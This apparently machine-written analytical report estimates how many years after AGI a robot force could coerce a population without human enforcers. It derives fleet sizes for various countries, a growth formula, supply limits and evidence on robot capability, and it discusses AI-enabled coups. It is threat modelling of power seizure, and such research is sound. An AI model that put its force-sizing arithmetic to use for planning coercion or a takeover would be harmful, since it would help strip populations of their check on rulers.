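# How the date of a robot army depends on doubling time, starting capacity and scarce inputs

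## The event being dated and how many robots it takes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. A robot force is a group of robots large and capable enough to coerce a population without human soldiers or police. The lag is the number of years from AGI to a robot force of a given size. Several analysts think it could be short, because AGI would supply the control software that robots now lack and factories could then make millions of robot bodies. The lag depends on engineering and manufacturing. It also depends on how many robots it takes to coerce a population, which is a question about politics and policing.

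*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) describes AGI as a system that a user could hand a task as if to a skilled employee, and this report uses that definition. Such software can design a gearbox or steer a robot arm, but it cannot block a road or guard a prison until somebody builds machines for it to control. Self-driving taxis suggest why this takes time. A contributor to Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* pointed out that Waymo basically has working self-driving technology and still needs years before most taxis are driverless, and thought that humanoid robots were nowhere near good enough to replace people.

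The lag between AGI and the robot force is separate from the date of AGI. With a six-year lag, the robot force arrives in 2034 if AGI comes in 2028 and in 2046 if it comes in 2040, although more robot factories would probably already be running if AGI came later.

### Why the lag matters

Rulers have always needed people to enforce their orders, and people can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the effects of advanced AI, starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, which spreads power through a society. Binder similarly argues that governments needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this helped keep governments accountable. He compares a fully automated state to one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its people.

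The political theorist Hannah Arendt discussed the idea long before current AI. She argued that no government has ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. In a passage reprinted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), she named robot soldiers as the only development that could change this. As Roger Berkowitz points out in his commentary for the Center, the ruler would still need people to build, program and maintain the machines, but an electrician finds it easier to justify his job than a soldier who has to shoot.

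While the lag lasts, a ruler with AGI still has to persuade or pay human enforcers, and legislatures and courts have time to set rules for military robots. Forecasts of the lag's length have a poor record. Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, quoted a prediction that robot soldiers would displace human ones "within a very few years". No army has replaced its human soldiers with robots in the 57 years since.

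### What the published estimates measure

Four sets of estimates supply most of the numbers for a modern calculation:

- Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, writing for Forethought in May 2025, estimated how fast an industrial economy run by AI and robots could grow.
- In January 2025 Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, reckoned that converted car factories could make about a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years.
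- Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, projected yearly output of humanoids, drones and other robots to 2030.
- Binder calculated in 2026 that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, with tens of millions of robots within a few years of AGI.

All four concern robot numbers or industrial growth. None gives a date when robots could coerce a population, and deriving one would require assuming how many robots that takes.

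The estimates also have different starting points. Todd's five years begin once robots can do many physical jobs, so they leave out the time needed to reach that point. Denain and Rivière start from a sudden jump in demand at the end of 2027 and assume that ordinary managers and workers run the expansion, with no help from advanced AI. Binder's model of the transition, in the second part of his technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, starts with full automation. To convert any of these estimates into a lag after AGI, one has to add or subtract the years between AGI and the estimate's starting point.

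A reader who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. A lag computed from these analyses is therefore the time a build-up would take if someone with the means chose to carry it out.

### From human forces to a target fleet

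The target fleet, N, is the number of robots that must be built before the event counts as having happened. A natural way to set N is to start with the people the robots would replace.

WorldAtlas' *The Largest Armies In The World* lists about 2.04 million active personnel in China, 1.48 million in India, 1.32 million in the United States, 1.28 million in North Korea and 1.13 million in Russia. Public counts disagree, most of all for countries at war. WorldAtlas puts Ukraine at around 730,000, while Tempo's *10 Largest Armies in the World by Active Personnel in 2026* puts it at 1.3 million. The standard source for many such lists is *The Military Balance*, a yearly survey by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. Our World in Data cautions that some of the survey's entries are estimates and that the series leaves out people not on active duty.

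WorldAtlas also leaves out paramilitaries, which is a serious omission here because many governments use them rather than the regular army against their own citizens. Police matter for the same reason. The arithmetic below assumes 300 officers per 100,000 people, a round working figure and not a measurement of any country. At that rate, a country of 340 million people, about the population of the United States, would have 1.02 million police, and a country of 1.4 billion, about the population of China or India, would have 4.2 million.

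Peacetime numbers are probably too low for rule by force alone. A police force can be small because most people obey most laws without an officer in sight. Arendt's argument implies that a government that has lost this willing support needs far more violence to get the same obedience. A ruler who relied on robots because people had stopped cooperating would be in that position.

Longer working hours, however, would reduce the number of robots needed. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes one robot could replace about four full-time workers, since a year has 8,760 hours and an employee works around 2,000 of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the ratio at about five, after allowing for holidays and sick leave. A checkpoint that must have one guard at every hour of the year needs between four and five human guards on rotation, but a single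 robot could do the job if it never had to stop.

The ratio holds for guard posts and patrols, where the work is measured in hours, but not for riots. If a riot requires a thousand officers in the same square on the same afternoon, replacing them takes a thousand robots, even though the robots could also work all night. Soldiers in the field already work far more than 40 hours a week, which narrows the robots' advantage further. A sensible estimate is therefore that each robot replaces one to four people, with the low end for a force that must be ready for mass unrest.

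Robots also spend time charging, travelling and under repair. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* quotes Melonie Wise, a robotics executive, as saying that many industrial customers want machines that work 99.99 percent of the time. She said the manufacturer Agility had achieved this in some applications, but not in general-purpose work. A robot that climbs stairs and meets resistance will do worse than one that moves boxes in a warehouse. The arithmetic here assumes that three-quarters of the surviving robots are on duty at any time.

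Robots also wear out. Todd assumes that a robot lasts for three years of continuous work and that yearly maintenance costs a third of its purchase price. A fleet of constant size would then have to replace a third of its robots every year. A fast-growing fleet replaces a smaller share because most of its robots are new. If the total number ever built doubles every year, only one-eighth of them are more than three years old; if it doubles every two years, about 35 percent are. These are civilian assumptions, and neither Todd nor Binder models robots under fire. Attack drones usually destroy themselves when they strike a target, so the number built far exceeds the number in hand. Vision of Humanity, a site of the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that Ukraine made nearly five million drones in 2025, and much of that output was ammunition rather than a growing fleet.

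Not every robot would go into the force. Binder expects the owners of automated industry to reinvest most of what it makes, because anyone who does not will fall behind competitors within a few years. Robots in the force would not be available to build factories. However, robot manufacturing is only 1.4 percent of output in his fastest-growing economy, so once that economy exists, a government could equip a large force without slowing growth much. The force and industry would compete most for robots in the early years, when robots are scarce and every factory needs them. One-tenth to one-half is a wide but reasonable range for the share of robots that would go into the force.

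These adjustments combine in one line:

N = H ÷ (s × a × v × k)

- H is the number of people whom the robots replace.
- s is the number of people one robot replaces.
- a is the share of surviving robots on duty.
- v is the share of all robots built that still work.
- k is the share of robots built that goes to the force instead of to factories.

The United States, for example, has 1.32 million active personnel and an assumed 1.02 million police, so H is 2.34 million. At four people per robot, 585,000 robots must be on duty. That number rises to 780,000 if a quarter of the fleet is off duty, and to about 890,000 if one-eighth of all robots have also worn out. N is then 1.8 million if half of production goes to the force, or 8.9 million if only a tenth does.

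The table repeats this calculation for other cases, with a = 0.75 and v = 0.875 throughout. The results are this report's own arithmetic. The medium-sized country has 50 million people and 200,000 soldiers, and police numbers in every row are calculated from the assumed density.

| Scale of country | People replaced | Four people per robot, half of output to the force | Four per robot, one-tenth to the force | One per robot, half to the force | One per robot, one-tenth to the force |
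|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized | 0.35 million | 0.27 million | 1.3 million | 1.1 million | 5.3 million |
| United States | 2.34 million | 1.8 million | 8.9 million | 7.1 million | 36 million |
| China | 6.24 million | 4.8 million | 24 million | 19 million | 95 million |

These estimates vary too widely for a single number to represent them, so the calculations below use three targets. One million robots is about right for a medium-sized country, but it is too few for the United States or China even on the most favourable assumptions in the table. Ten million is enough for the United States unless robots replace people one for one and factories also take nine-tenths of output. A hundred million is enough for a country of China's size even on the least favourable assumptions. It is also roughly the number needed for a world police force. At 300 officers per 100,000 people, a population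 of eight billion needs 24 million officers, which the same formula converts to about 91 million robots at four people per robot and one-tenth of output.

A coup needs far fewer robots. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion is typically several hundred soldiers, so a few thousand capable robots might be enough. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree alone sold more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity, though none of them could do a soldier's job. The number of robots would therefore stop being an obstacle to a coup almost as soon as a suitable design existed. The three targets instead mark the point at which a ruler could keep governing without human enforcers.

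### Drones, four-legged robots and humanoids

The formula treats robots as interchangeable, although they aren't. Denain and Rivière estimate that in 2025 the world made about 16 million drones, 81,000 quadrupeds (four-legged robots) and 16,000 humanoids. The next table shows how many years each industry would need to build the three targets if output stayed at its 2025 level. These figures show how much production of each type still needs to grow. They are not forecasts, because output is growing.

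| Type of robot | 2025 output | Years to 1 million | Years to 10 million | Years to 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 16 million | 0.06 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 12 | 123 | 1,235 |
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 63 | 625 | 6,250 |

If drones suffice, numbers are not the constraint. Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10 million-drone army* (2026) reports a warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that a single leader could in theory control an army of ten million autonomous drones. At the 2025 production rate, which includes civilian models, making that many drones would take under eight months. The constraint today is control. Vision of Humanity describes a demonstration in which one operator directed more than 200 autonomous drones. At that ratio, flying ten million drones at once would need up to 50,000 operators,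 each of whom could refuse an order. AGI would remove the need for operators, so for drones most of the lag would be spent on software, weapons and organisation, and little on waiting for factories.

Whether drones are enough depends on what coercion requires. A drone can watch a street, follow a person and kill him, but it cannot handcuff him and take him to a cell. A small drone can fly through an open door and film a room, but it cannot force a lock, empty a cupboard or move a barricade. Nor can it hold ground as a guard does. Small battery-powered drones stay up for well under an hour, and a permanent watch over one crossroads takes several of them in rotation, so the ratio of one machine to four people does not apply to drones.

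A government willing to kill on sight may not need to arrest many people, since the threat could empty the streets and make suspects turn themselves in. Arendt imagined the robot soldier as letting one man destroy whomever he pleased at the push of a button. Drones could plausibly create that kind of terror, but they would be less suited to the routine work of a state that wants its population alive and productive, such as guarding prisoners, seizing goods or checking papers at a door. Because the definition of a robot force rules out human police, machines on the ground would have to do this work.

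Quadrupeds could do some police work. Companies already buy them for inspection, security and surveillance, and entry-level models cost around $1,600. They can patrol and block a passage, but standard models have no arms. Humanoids can use stairs, vehicles and doors made for people, and one with good hands could in principle do everything a police officer does. Binder expects many robots to look nothing like people, and a two-armed robot on wheels or tracks might handle most police work at lower cost. Humanoids are the cautious choice for estimating the lag because they could do the whole job and start from the smallest base.

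A mixed force is more likely than one with a single type of robot. Each type in a mixed force needs its own target and production figures, and the date of the army is when the last type reaches its target. Suppose a ruler wants 900,000 drones and 100,000 humanoids. At 2025 output, the drones would take about three weeks to build and the humanoids more than six years.

Sales figures are a misleading guide to these numbers. Denain and Rivière say that most humanoid purchases today are for research or marketing, because the machines can do little useful work. Their count of 33 million wheeled robots a year consists mostly of vacuum cleaners. Even military robots will mostly scout, clear mines and carry supplies rather than fight, according to Vision of Humanity's summary of the analyst Andreas Urbanski. Binder models a stock of 20 million robots around the fourth year after full automation,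 but these replace workers, chiefly in factories and construction. Only those that a government could arm, retrain and spare would count towards a force.

Mixing robot types within one estimate causes larger errors. This happens when a writer combines the output of drone factories, the growth rate of quadrupeds and the abilities of a humanoid as if all three described one machine. Humanoid production would have to double ten times to match the number of drones made in 2025, so an estimate that starts from drones and ends with robots making arrests leaves out the years those doublings would take.

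## The formula for the lag and what each assumption does in it

For a given target fleet N, the lag is the sum of three periods:

Lag = W + S + t

W is the design time, the years from AGI to a robot good enough to mass-produce for the job. S is the start-up delay, the time between deciding to expand production and the first output of new factories. The growth time, t, runs from that first output until the total number of robots built reaches N. An analyst has to estimate W and S directly but can calculate t from N, the starting capacity P and the production doubling time d. P is the number of robots made per year when expansion begins, and d is the time it takes yearly output to double.

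### From yearly output to the size of the fleet

If yearly output starts at P and doubles every d years, after t years the factories make P × 2^(t/d) robots a year. The fleet is the running total of that output.

1. During the first d years, output climbs from P to 2P. Its average over that time is P/ln 2, or about 1.44P (ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693). The factories therefore build P·d/ln 2 robots in the first doubling period.
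2. Every later period starts from twice the output of the one before it and adds twice as many robots. After n periods the total is the first period's production times 1 + 2 + 4 and so on, which comes to 2^n − 1.
3. The number of periods in t years is t/d. Integrating the output curve gives the same result when t/d is not a whole number:

Robots built after t years = (P·d/ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1)

To find the growth time, set this total equal to N and solve for t:

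t = d × log2(1 + N·ln 2/(P·d))

The logarithm to base 2 counts how many times output must double, and d converts that count into years.

Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, derived the same equation to find how long a finite resource lasts when consumption grows each year. In his version, N is the known stock and P is current consumption. Bartlett noted that the equation also works for some shrinking rates of consumption. If robot output shrank every year, the running total could level off below N, and the equation would then have no solution. Wartime industries do shrink. For example, Denain and Rivière point out that American military production in the Second World War fell sharply as soon as demand disappeared.

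Published growth rates must be converted to doubling times before they can be used as d. Bartlett writes growth as a continuous yearly rate k, which gives a doubling time of ln 2/k years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the same convention, so its rate of 0.79 a year means a doubling time of 0.88 years. Misreading 0.79 as 79 percent more output each year would give 1.19 years. Other sources give a yearly multiplier m, for which the doubling time is 1/log₂ m years. Output that triples every year therefore doubles about every seven and a half months.

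### The base case

This example uses a target of ten million robots, a starting capacity of 200,000 a year and a doubling time of one year. The starting capacity is Denain and Rivière's projection for humanoids at the end of 2027. N·ln 2/(P·d) is 34.7. Adding 1 gives 35.7, which has a base-2 logarithm of 5.16, so the growth time is about 5.2 years. The table shows the build-up year by year. These figures and all the lags below are this report's own calculations, not published estimates.

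| End of year | Yearly output by then | Robots built during the year | Total built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400,000 | 289,000 | 289,000 |
| 2 | 800,000 | 577,000 | 866,000 |
| 3 | 1.6 million | 1.15 million | 2.0 million |
| 4 | 3.2 million | 2.3 million | 4.3 million |
| 5 | 6.4 million | 4.6 million | 8.9 million |

The total passes ten million about eight weeks into the sixth year. Halfway through the growth time, only 14 percent of the robots exist, and the factories build more than half of them in the last twelve months. Anyone judging the danger by the number of robots would therefore see little to worry about for most of the build-up.

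With a design time of two years and a start-up delay of nine months, the whole lag is 2 + 0.75 + 5.16, or about 7.9 years. The design time and start-up delay are illustrative. Two years is a placeholder, and nine months is the longest Denain and Rivière think a new factory in China would take if money were unlimited.

The formula leaves out robots made before the expansion, but this has little effect on the date. If humanoid output had been doubling every nine months until then, about 216,000 robots would already have been made. Counting them all towards the target would bring the date forward by 11 days.

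### How far each assumption moves the date

Each extra year of design time or start-up delay adds one year to the lag, whatever the size of the robot fleet and however fast the factories grow.

The target and the starting capacity have a weaker effect because they sit inside the logarithm. They enter the formula only as the ratio N/P, the number of years the original factories would need if they never expanded. In the base case that ratio is 50 years, and doubling capacity every year cuts the time needed to 5.2 years. Doubling the starting capacity or halving the target saves roughly one doubling time. A tenfold change in either moves the date by about 3.3 doubling times, since the base-2 logarithm of ten is 3.32.

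That rule is accurate only when N is large relative to P. Raising the target from ten million to a hundred million adds 3.3 years to the base case, but lowering it to one million saves only 3.0 years. This is because the early years of growth produce few robots and take up a larger share of a short build-up.

Because growth time depends on the logarithm of N, the number of robots needed to coerce a population, even a large disagreement over N changes it fairly little. The estimates for the United States above ran from 1.8 million to 36 million robots, a twentyfold range, but on the base-case inputs the growth time for the larger fleet is only about four years longer, though that is still a long time in politics.

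The doubling time affects the length of the growth phase more than any other input, because it multiplies the number of doublings. Todd calculates that going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled every year. A commenter on Todd's article suggested that a wartime effort might achieve tenfold growth a year, in which case the same increase would take five years.

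Both figures describe yearly output, for which the growth time is exactly proportional to d. For a fleet, the growth time rises slightly less than proportionally. When output doubles more slowly, the factories spend longer at each level of production and build more robots at that level, so they reach the target after fewer doublings. In the base case, raising the doubling time from one year to two lengthens the growth time from 5.2 years to 8.4, whereas exact proportionality would give 10.3.

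Slower growth also slightly raises the total number of robots the factories must build, because more of them wear out before the fleet is complete. With a doubling time of two years instead of one, the factories have to build about a third more robots to reach the same working force, which adds most of a year to the lag.

All of this assumes that d is constant. If it changes, one can split the build-up into stages and apply the fleet formula to each. The yearly output at the end of one stage becomes the starting capacity of the next, and the robots already built are subtracted from the target.

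The formula also helps compare other people's guesses. A contributor to the Asterisk discussion thought it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working human-like prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. That period starts once the design works, so it should be compared with S + t rather than the whole lag. On the base-case inputs, S + t is 9.2 years for 100 million robots and 12.5 years for a billion, towards the fast end of the contributor's range.

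### When an input runs short

Exponential growth stops if some part or material runs out. The supply ceiling, C, is the most robots per year that the supply of one input allows. Once output reaches C, the fleet grows in a straight line, and the remaining time is the shortfall divided by C. Output reaches the ceiling after d × log2(C/P) years, by which time the factories have built (C − P)·d/ln 2 robots. The growth time is then

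t = d × log2(C/P) + (N − (C − P)·d/ln 2)/C

This version applies only if the ceiling is below the level yearly output would otherwise reach on the day the fleet is complete. That level is P + N·ln 2/d, or 7.1 million robots in the base case. Once output hits the ceiling, every additional million robots takes the same amount of time. The lag then grows in proportion to the added robots instead of logarithmically, so a bad guess at N causes a larger error in the estimate.

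### Common errors

Output, the fleet and the economy can each have a different doubling time. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) measure speed by the doubling time of the fleet, the number of robots in the world, and put the most recent doubling at six years. A fleet can double even when output does not grow. For example, a factory that makes 200,000 robots every year has built 200,000 after one year and 400,000 after two.

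In the base case, the fleet triples during the second year while output only doubles, and their growth rates nearly match by the fifth. Using six years as d in the formula would give a growth time of 16.6 years instead of 5.2.

The number of robots can grow much faster than the economy. Binder's automated economy eventually doubles about once a year, but its electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time, because so little of today's industry makes the machinery needed for expansion. The number of robots grows many times over during the same period, since a small industry can outgrow the economy around it by outbidding other buyers for machinery and workers. Davidson and Hadshar likewise caution that robot doubling times will not at first match the pace of industrial expansion, because there will be far fewer robots than people.

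Binder's yearly doubling comes from a self-reproduction rate, the fastest yearly rate at which a fully automated economy could copy its own factories and machines. That rate is a reasonable guide to d late in a long build-up, when robot makers can no longer draw on the rest of industry, but a poor guide to d in the first few years.

Analysts can also count factory construction time twice by mistake. S covers the wait for the first new factories. After that, builders start new plants while earlier ones are opening, and d includes the construction time of these later plants. The capital requirements for each industry in *The AI Industrial Explosion* already include some of the cost of waiting for buildings, because investors' money is tied up during construction. When Binder adds the further cost of waiting in a fast-growing economy, a one-year delay for structures cuts the growth rate from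 0.79 to 0.60 a year and lengthens the doubling time from 0.88 to 1.16 years. A d of 1.16 years therefore already includes the delay, and adding another year for each new round of factories would count it twice.

Binder's delays can't be used for S either, because they measure how long money is tied up on average. Builders spend the money gradually, so that average is only about half the construction period. A six-month project counts as a three-month delay, but S has to cover all six months.

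Historical data can introduce the same mistake. Suppose output stays flat for nine months after the decision to expand and then doubles three times in three years. An analyst who averages over the whole 3.75 years will get a doubling time of 1.25 years, which already includes the initial wait. Adding S = 0.75 then makes the base-case lag about 11 months too long. If the doubling time is averaged from the day of the decision, S should be zero.

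Finally, adding the phases together is wrong wherever they could overlap. Denain and Rivière expect manufacturers to build robot factories and expand the supply of reducers (the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints) at the same time, and to train most of the workers during construction. Jobs that run in parallel take only as long as the longest one. If the factory takes nine months and the gearbox plant twelve, S is twelve months, not twenty-one.

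A government in a hurry could also start building factories before engineers had finished designing the robot. If the whole start-up delay fell within the design time, the base-case lag would drop from 7.9 years to 7.2, but a late design change could force manufacturers to rebuild the production line. A builder who waits for a finished design will take the full W + S + t. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to take over physical work gradually, so manufacturers might already be making large numbers of simpler robots when the final design was ready, and P would be higher.

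## Time to a working design

The design time, W, ends when engineers have a robot worth making in the hundreds of thousands. The base case used a placeholder of two years. A better estimate depends on what the robot has to do, how close the robots of 2026 came to doing it, and how much AI could speed up the remaining work.

### What the robot has to do

*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note on neglected questions in AI safety, lists dexterity, long-duration autonomy, self-repair and swarm coordination as possible technical requirements for a robot army. A robot that replaces police must also work outdoors and cope with people who fight back.

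Police work involves long sequences of steps, so small error rates add up. To arrest someone, a robot has to find the right address, open the door, climb the stairs, recognise the person, hold him without killing him and get him into a vehicle. Suppose an arrest takes ten steps and the robot cannot retry any step that fails. If it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it completes about 60 percent of arrests. At 99 percent per step it completes about 90 percent, and at 99.9 percent it completes about 99 percent.

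Batteries are a second weakness. The best quadrupeds run for two hours on a charge, according to *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain's 2026 review of robot performance for Epoch AI. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and rough ground. The estimate of the target fleet assumed that three-quarters of the robots are on duty at any time. A robot that works for two hours per charge can meet that target only by returning to work within 40 minutes, which leaves no time for repairs. Swapping batteries would solve most of the problem but would require spare packs and places to change them.

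Durability may matter more than either. In the Asterisk discussion, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes Understanding AI, described a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two and need repairs after a few days. He noted that a human body can work for decades. Factories that make 200,000 robots a year can sustain a fleet of 600,000 if each robot lasts three years, but only about 17,000 if each lasts a month and nobody can repair it.

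A coup could therefore use less reliable robots than a permanent police force would need. Lee conceded that weekly breakdowns would be tolerable if an AI needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, because it could keep repairing or replacing them. A ruler who needs ten million robots at work for years cannot repair or replace them that often.

The evidence on outdoor work is mixed. Rivière and Denain report that a Unitree humanoid walked in snow at −47°C for several hours, and that a control system from SkildAI can adapt to jammed motors and missing limbs. But military quadrupeds have trouble in mud, according to the notes on a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The notes also cite a Forbes report that Ukraine's robot dogs failed in war because they couldn't hide from the Russians. None of the 14 tasks that Rivière and Denain review involves a person trying to stop the robot.

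### Binder's case for a short design time

Binder expects robots to follow quickly from AGI. He argues that an AI that can do every remote job, including mechanical engineering and animation, must have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction. Those skills, he says, would also let it operate a machine.

Binder then argues that the machines are already good enough. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and people have later used remote control to build underwater structures and perform surgery. He also thinks a robot doesn't need a human hand. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers moved by a cable and no sense of touch. Factories can also change to suit the robot, for example by mounting a tool directly on its arm.

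These examples show that simple hardware can do skilled work under good control, but they are weaker evidence about a robot police officer. A manipulator in a nuclear plant stays in place, runs on mains power and has technicians nearby. An amputee with a hook still has a human shoulder, a sense of balance and often another hand. A robot police officer would also have to handle staircases and front doors as they are, because a ruler cannot refit a whole country the way a factory owner can rebuild a workplace around a robot. It could break down some doors instead of using the handle, but it would still have to deal with the people and obstacles inside.

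Binder's first step also depends on what counts as remote work. People already control robots remotely as a job. If AGI must do that job as well as a person, it can control robots by definition, and W covers only the hardware. If AGI only has to do office work, research and programming, the claim that it could also control robots is a prediction that could be wrong. Defining AGI as AI that can do the cognitive work people do allows either reading.

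How AGI is defined doesn't affect when the robot army arrives. If AI takes two years to learn to control a body, a strict definition counts those years before AGI, so AGI comes two years later and the lag from AGI to the army is two years shorter than under a loose definition. An analyst who combines an AGI date from a forecast based on office work with a design time from Binder's argument would leave those two years out.

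### Can general-purpose AI control a robot?

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested how far language models' skill at other work carries over to robots. They gave general-purpose models from several companies control of a robot arm, a quadruped and a humanoid, mostly in simulation. In some tests the models issued each movement themselves, and in others the models wrote a control program, trained a controller or supervised one that had already learned to move.

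The models mostly failed at controlling robots directly. They completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, and none of them got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position. They were also far too slow for a legged robot, which needs about 83 commands a second. The models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model generated its next command.

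The models did much better when they supervised a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. On familiar tasks, they still did worse than that system alone, because they overrode good movements. The strongest models had some success on three new tasks that the system could not do alone. When the researchers gave the models a cursor for checking what lay at a chosen point and how far away it was, the best model's success rate when controlling the arm directly rose from 6 to 32 percent on a set of ten tasks.

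These results count against the idea that skill at desk work automatically carries over to controlling robots. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, yet models of the same period could rarely pick up a plate and put it where it belonged. However, an AGI could write or train a fast controller and supervise it rather than command every joint itself, as the tested models did with some success on the quadruped.

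Progress has also been quick. On Berman and colleagues' overall score, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.389, against 0.115 for the older Claude Opus 4. Writing about a separate experiment with robot dogs, Anthropic attributes its models' gains to general scaling rather than a concerted effort at robotics. On NVIDIA's leaderboard for robot control systems that attempt many tasks, a system built around a language model succeeded in 86 percent of attempts, compared with 49 percent for the best vision-language-action model listed. But the leading system moved its arm at only eight centimetres a second, far too slowly to restrain anyone.

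Control will therefore probably take up a small part of W, perhaps months, if AI is good enough at everything else to count as AGI. A ruler would still need a robot body that lasts and enough practice in the places where the robot will work.

### How well robots performed in 2025 and 2026

The table gives a selection from Rivière and Denain's February 2026 review, which looked for the best autonomous robot of any shape for each task. Many of the figures come from the companies themselves.

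| Task and robot | Success rate | Speed | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and unloading goods in warehouses (Amazon's Vulcan, Boston Dynamics' Stretch) | Over 99%, according to roboticists | Close to human or faster | Staff deal with items that Vulcan cannot handle and bring Stretch to the right place |
| Plugging connectors into battery packs (humanoids at the battery maker CATL) | 99%, the company's claim | Human speed | Not reported |
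| Folding napkins for 24 hours (DYNA Robotics) | 99.4% | About 60% of human speed | None |
| Sorting parcels for one hour (Figure's humanoid) | About 95% | Four times slower | None reported; the robot recovered from its errors |
| Folding clothes (Physical Intelligence) | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | At least ten times slower on jeans | Shirts must already be buttoned |
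| Household challenges such as unlocking a door with a key (Physical Intelligence) | About 52% on average | Five times slower with the key | Training on demonstrations of each task |
| Taking rubbish out of buildings (Loki Robotics) | Not reported | About ten times slower | Remote operators stepped in for many unusual cases |
| Assembling a simple IKEA shelf (University of California, Berkeley) | Not reported | Not reported | A person did all the screwing |

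Robots perform best when the objects or surroundings hardly vary. Napkins are all alike, and a warehouse owner can arrange the building around the robot. Robots do much worse at transfer, which means handling new objects and places without retraining. Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main obstacle between demonstrations and commercial use. Stanford's AI Index found that robots fail about 88 percent of household tasks (Ticong, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*). That figure is compatible with the 99 percent for napkins because companies choose which tasks to demonstrate.

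Transfer is improving. Developers now train one large model on many kinds of robot data and then adapt it to each task, instead of training a new model every time. The Toyota Research Institute compared the two methods in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, and the large model did at least as well on nearly all tasks. Physical Intelligence trained a tidying robot on data from about 104 homes and reported that it could then tidy homes that were not in that data, although it often failed on the first try. A police robot would face a harder problem, because almost every building would be new to it and some of the people inside would have blocked the way.

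Armies are already using simpler machines. According to notes on Metaculus, Ukraine deployed 15,000 ground robots in 2025, with 30,000 expected in 2026. These figures do not measure how often missions succeeded or how much of the driving people did, but they do suggest that an army will buy robots without hands if they can carry loads under fire. Even so, Metaculus forecasters give only a 40 percent chance that any national army will have 5,000 quadrupeds in an active conflict zone before 2031. That forecast depends on military demand as well as on how well the robots work.

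### Brooks on touch and hands

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks argued that current methods will not give humanoids human-like dexterity. Brooks has built robots for decades and founded Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of factory robots. He wrote that expecting humanoids to take over manual jobs and do them as well as people "any time within decades is pure fantasy thinking".

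The dominant robot hand is still the parallel-jaw gripper, a pair of fingers that open and close together, which engineers developed in the mid-1960s. Researchers have since built many hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks argues that none has had the strength, robustness and working life that industry needs. If this is still true when AGI arrives, better software will not fix it.

The other part concerns training data. Companies such as Tesla and Figure train their humanoids on video of people at work. Video records where a hand goes, but not how hard it presses or what the fingers feel. Brooks points out that earlier machine learning successes relied on engineers who knew which parts of a signal mattered. Speech recognition, for instance, built on decades of work by telephone engineers on what a listener needs to hear. In the Asterisk discussion, the interviewer Clara Collier summarised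 Brooks as saying that the sensors needed to record human touch do not really exist yet.

Later evidence counts against the data argument. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, proposed a set of household challenges that he thought would be hard for robots without a sense of touch. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots had turned a key in a lock and spread peanut butter, guided only by cameras. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, Holson admitted that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with vision and simple grippers.

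These robots succeeded only about half the time, and Physical Intelligence did not show the task of using a key working on unfamiliar locks. Some failures came from hardware. eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test* notes that a gripper too wide for a shirt sleeve will fail however good the control system is. The challenge therefore weakened Brooks' claim that robots must feel what they touch, but not his point about robust hands.

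Brooks is also pessimistic mainly about robots that copy the human body. He expects many machines to be called humanoids fifteen years after he wrote, but he thinks they will look like neither people nor today's humanoids. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in this view. A police robot with wheels or tracks and strong grippers might avoid some of the problems he describes, but it would need a way to climb stairs without legs.

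If a design did depend on a breakthrough in touch, the wait could be long. Brooks estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that new research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, and sometimes much longer. Those times are for human researchers, and AGI could shorten them.

### Lee and Cotra on the road from prototype to product

Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years from a working prototype to 100 million or more robots includes both design and production. He starts from a prototype that can do what a person can do, and ends with robots that are cheap and easy to repair. Making the prototype durable and affordable is design work and belongs in W, while building the factories belongs in the start-up delay and the growth time.

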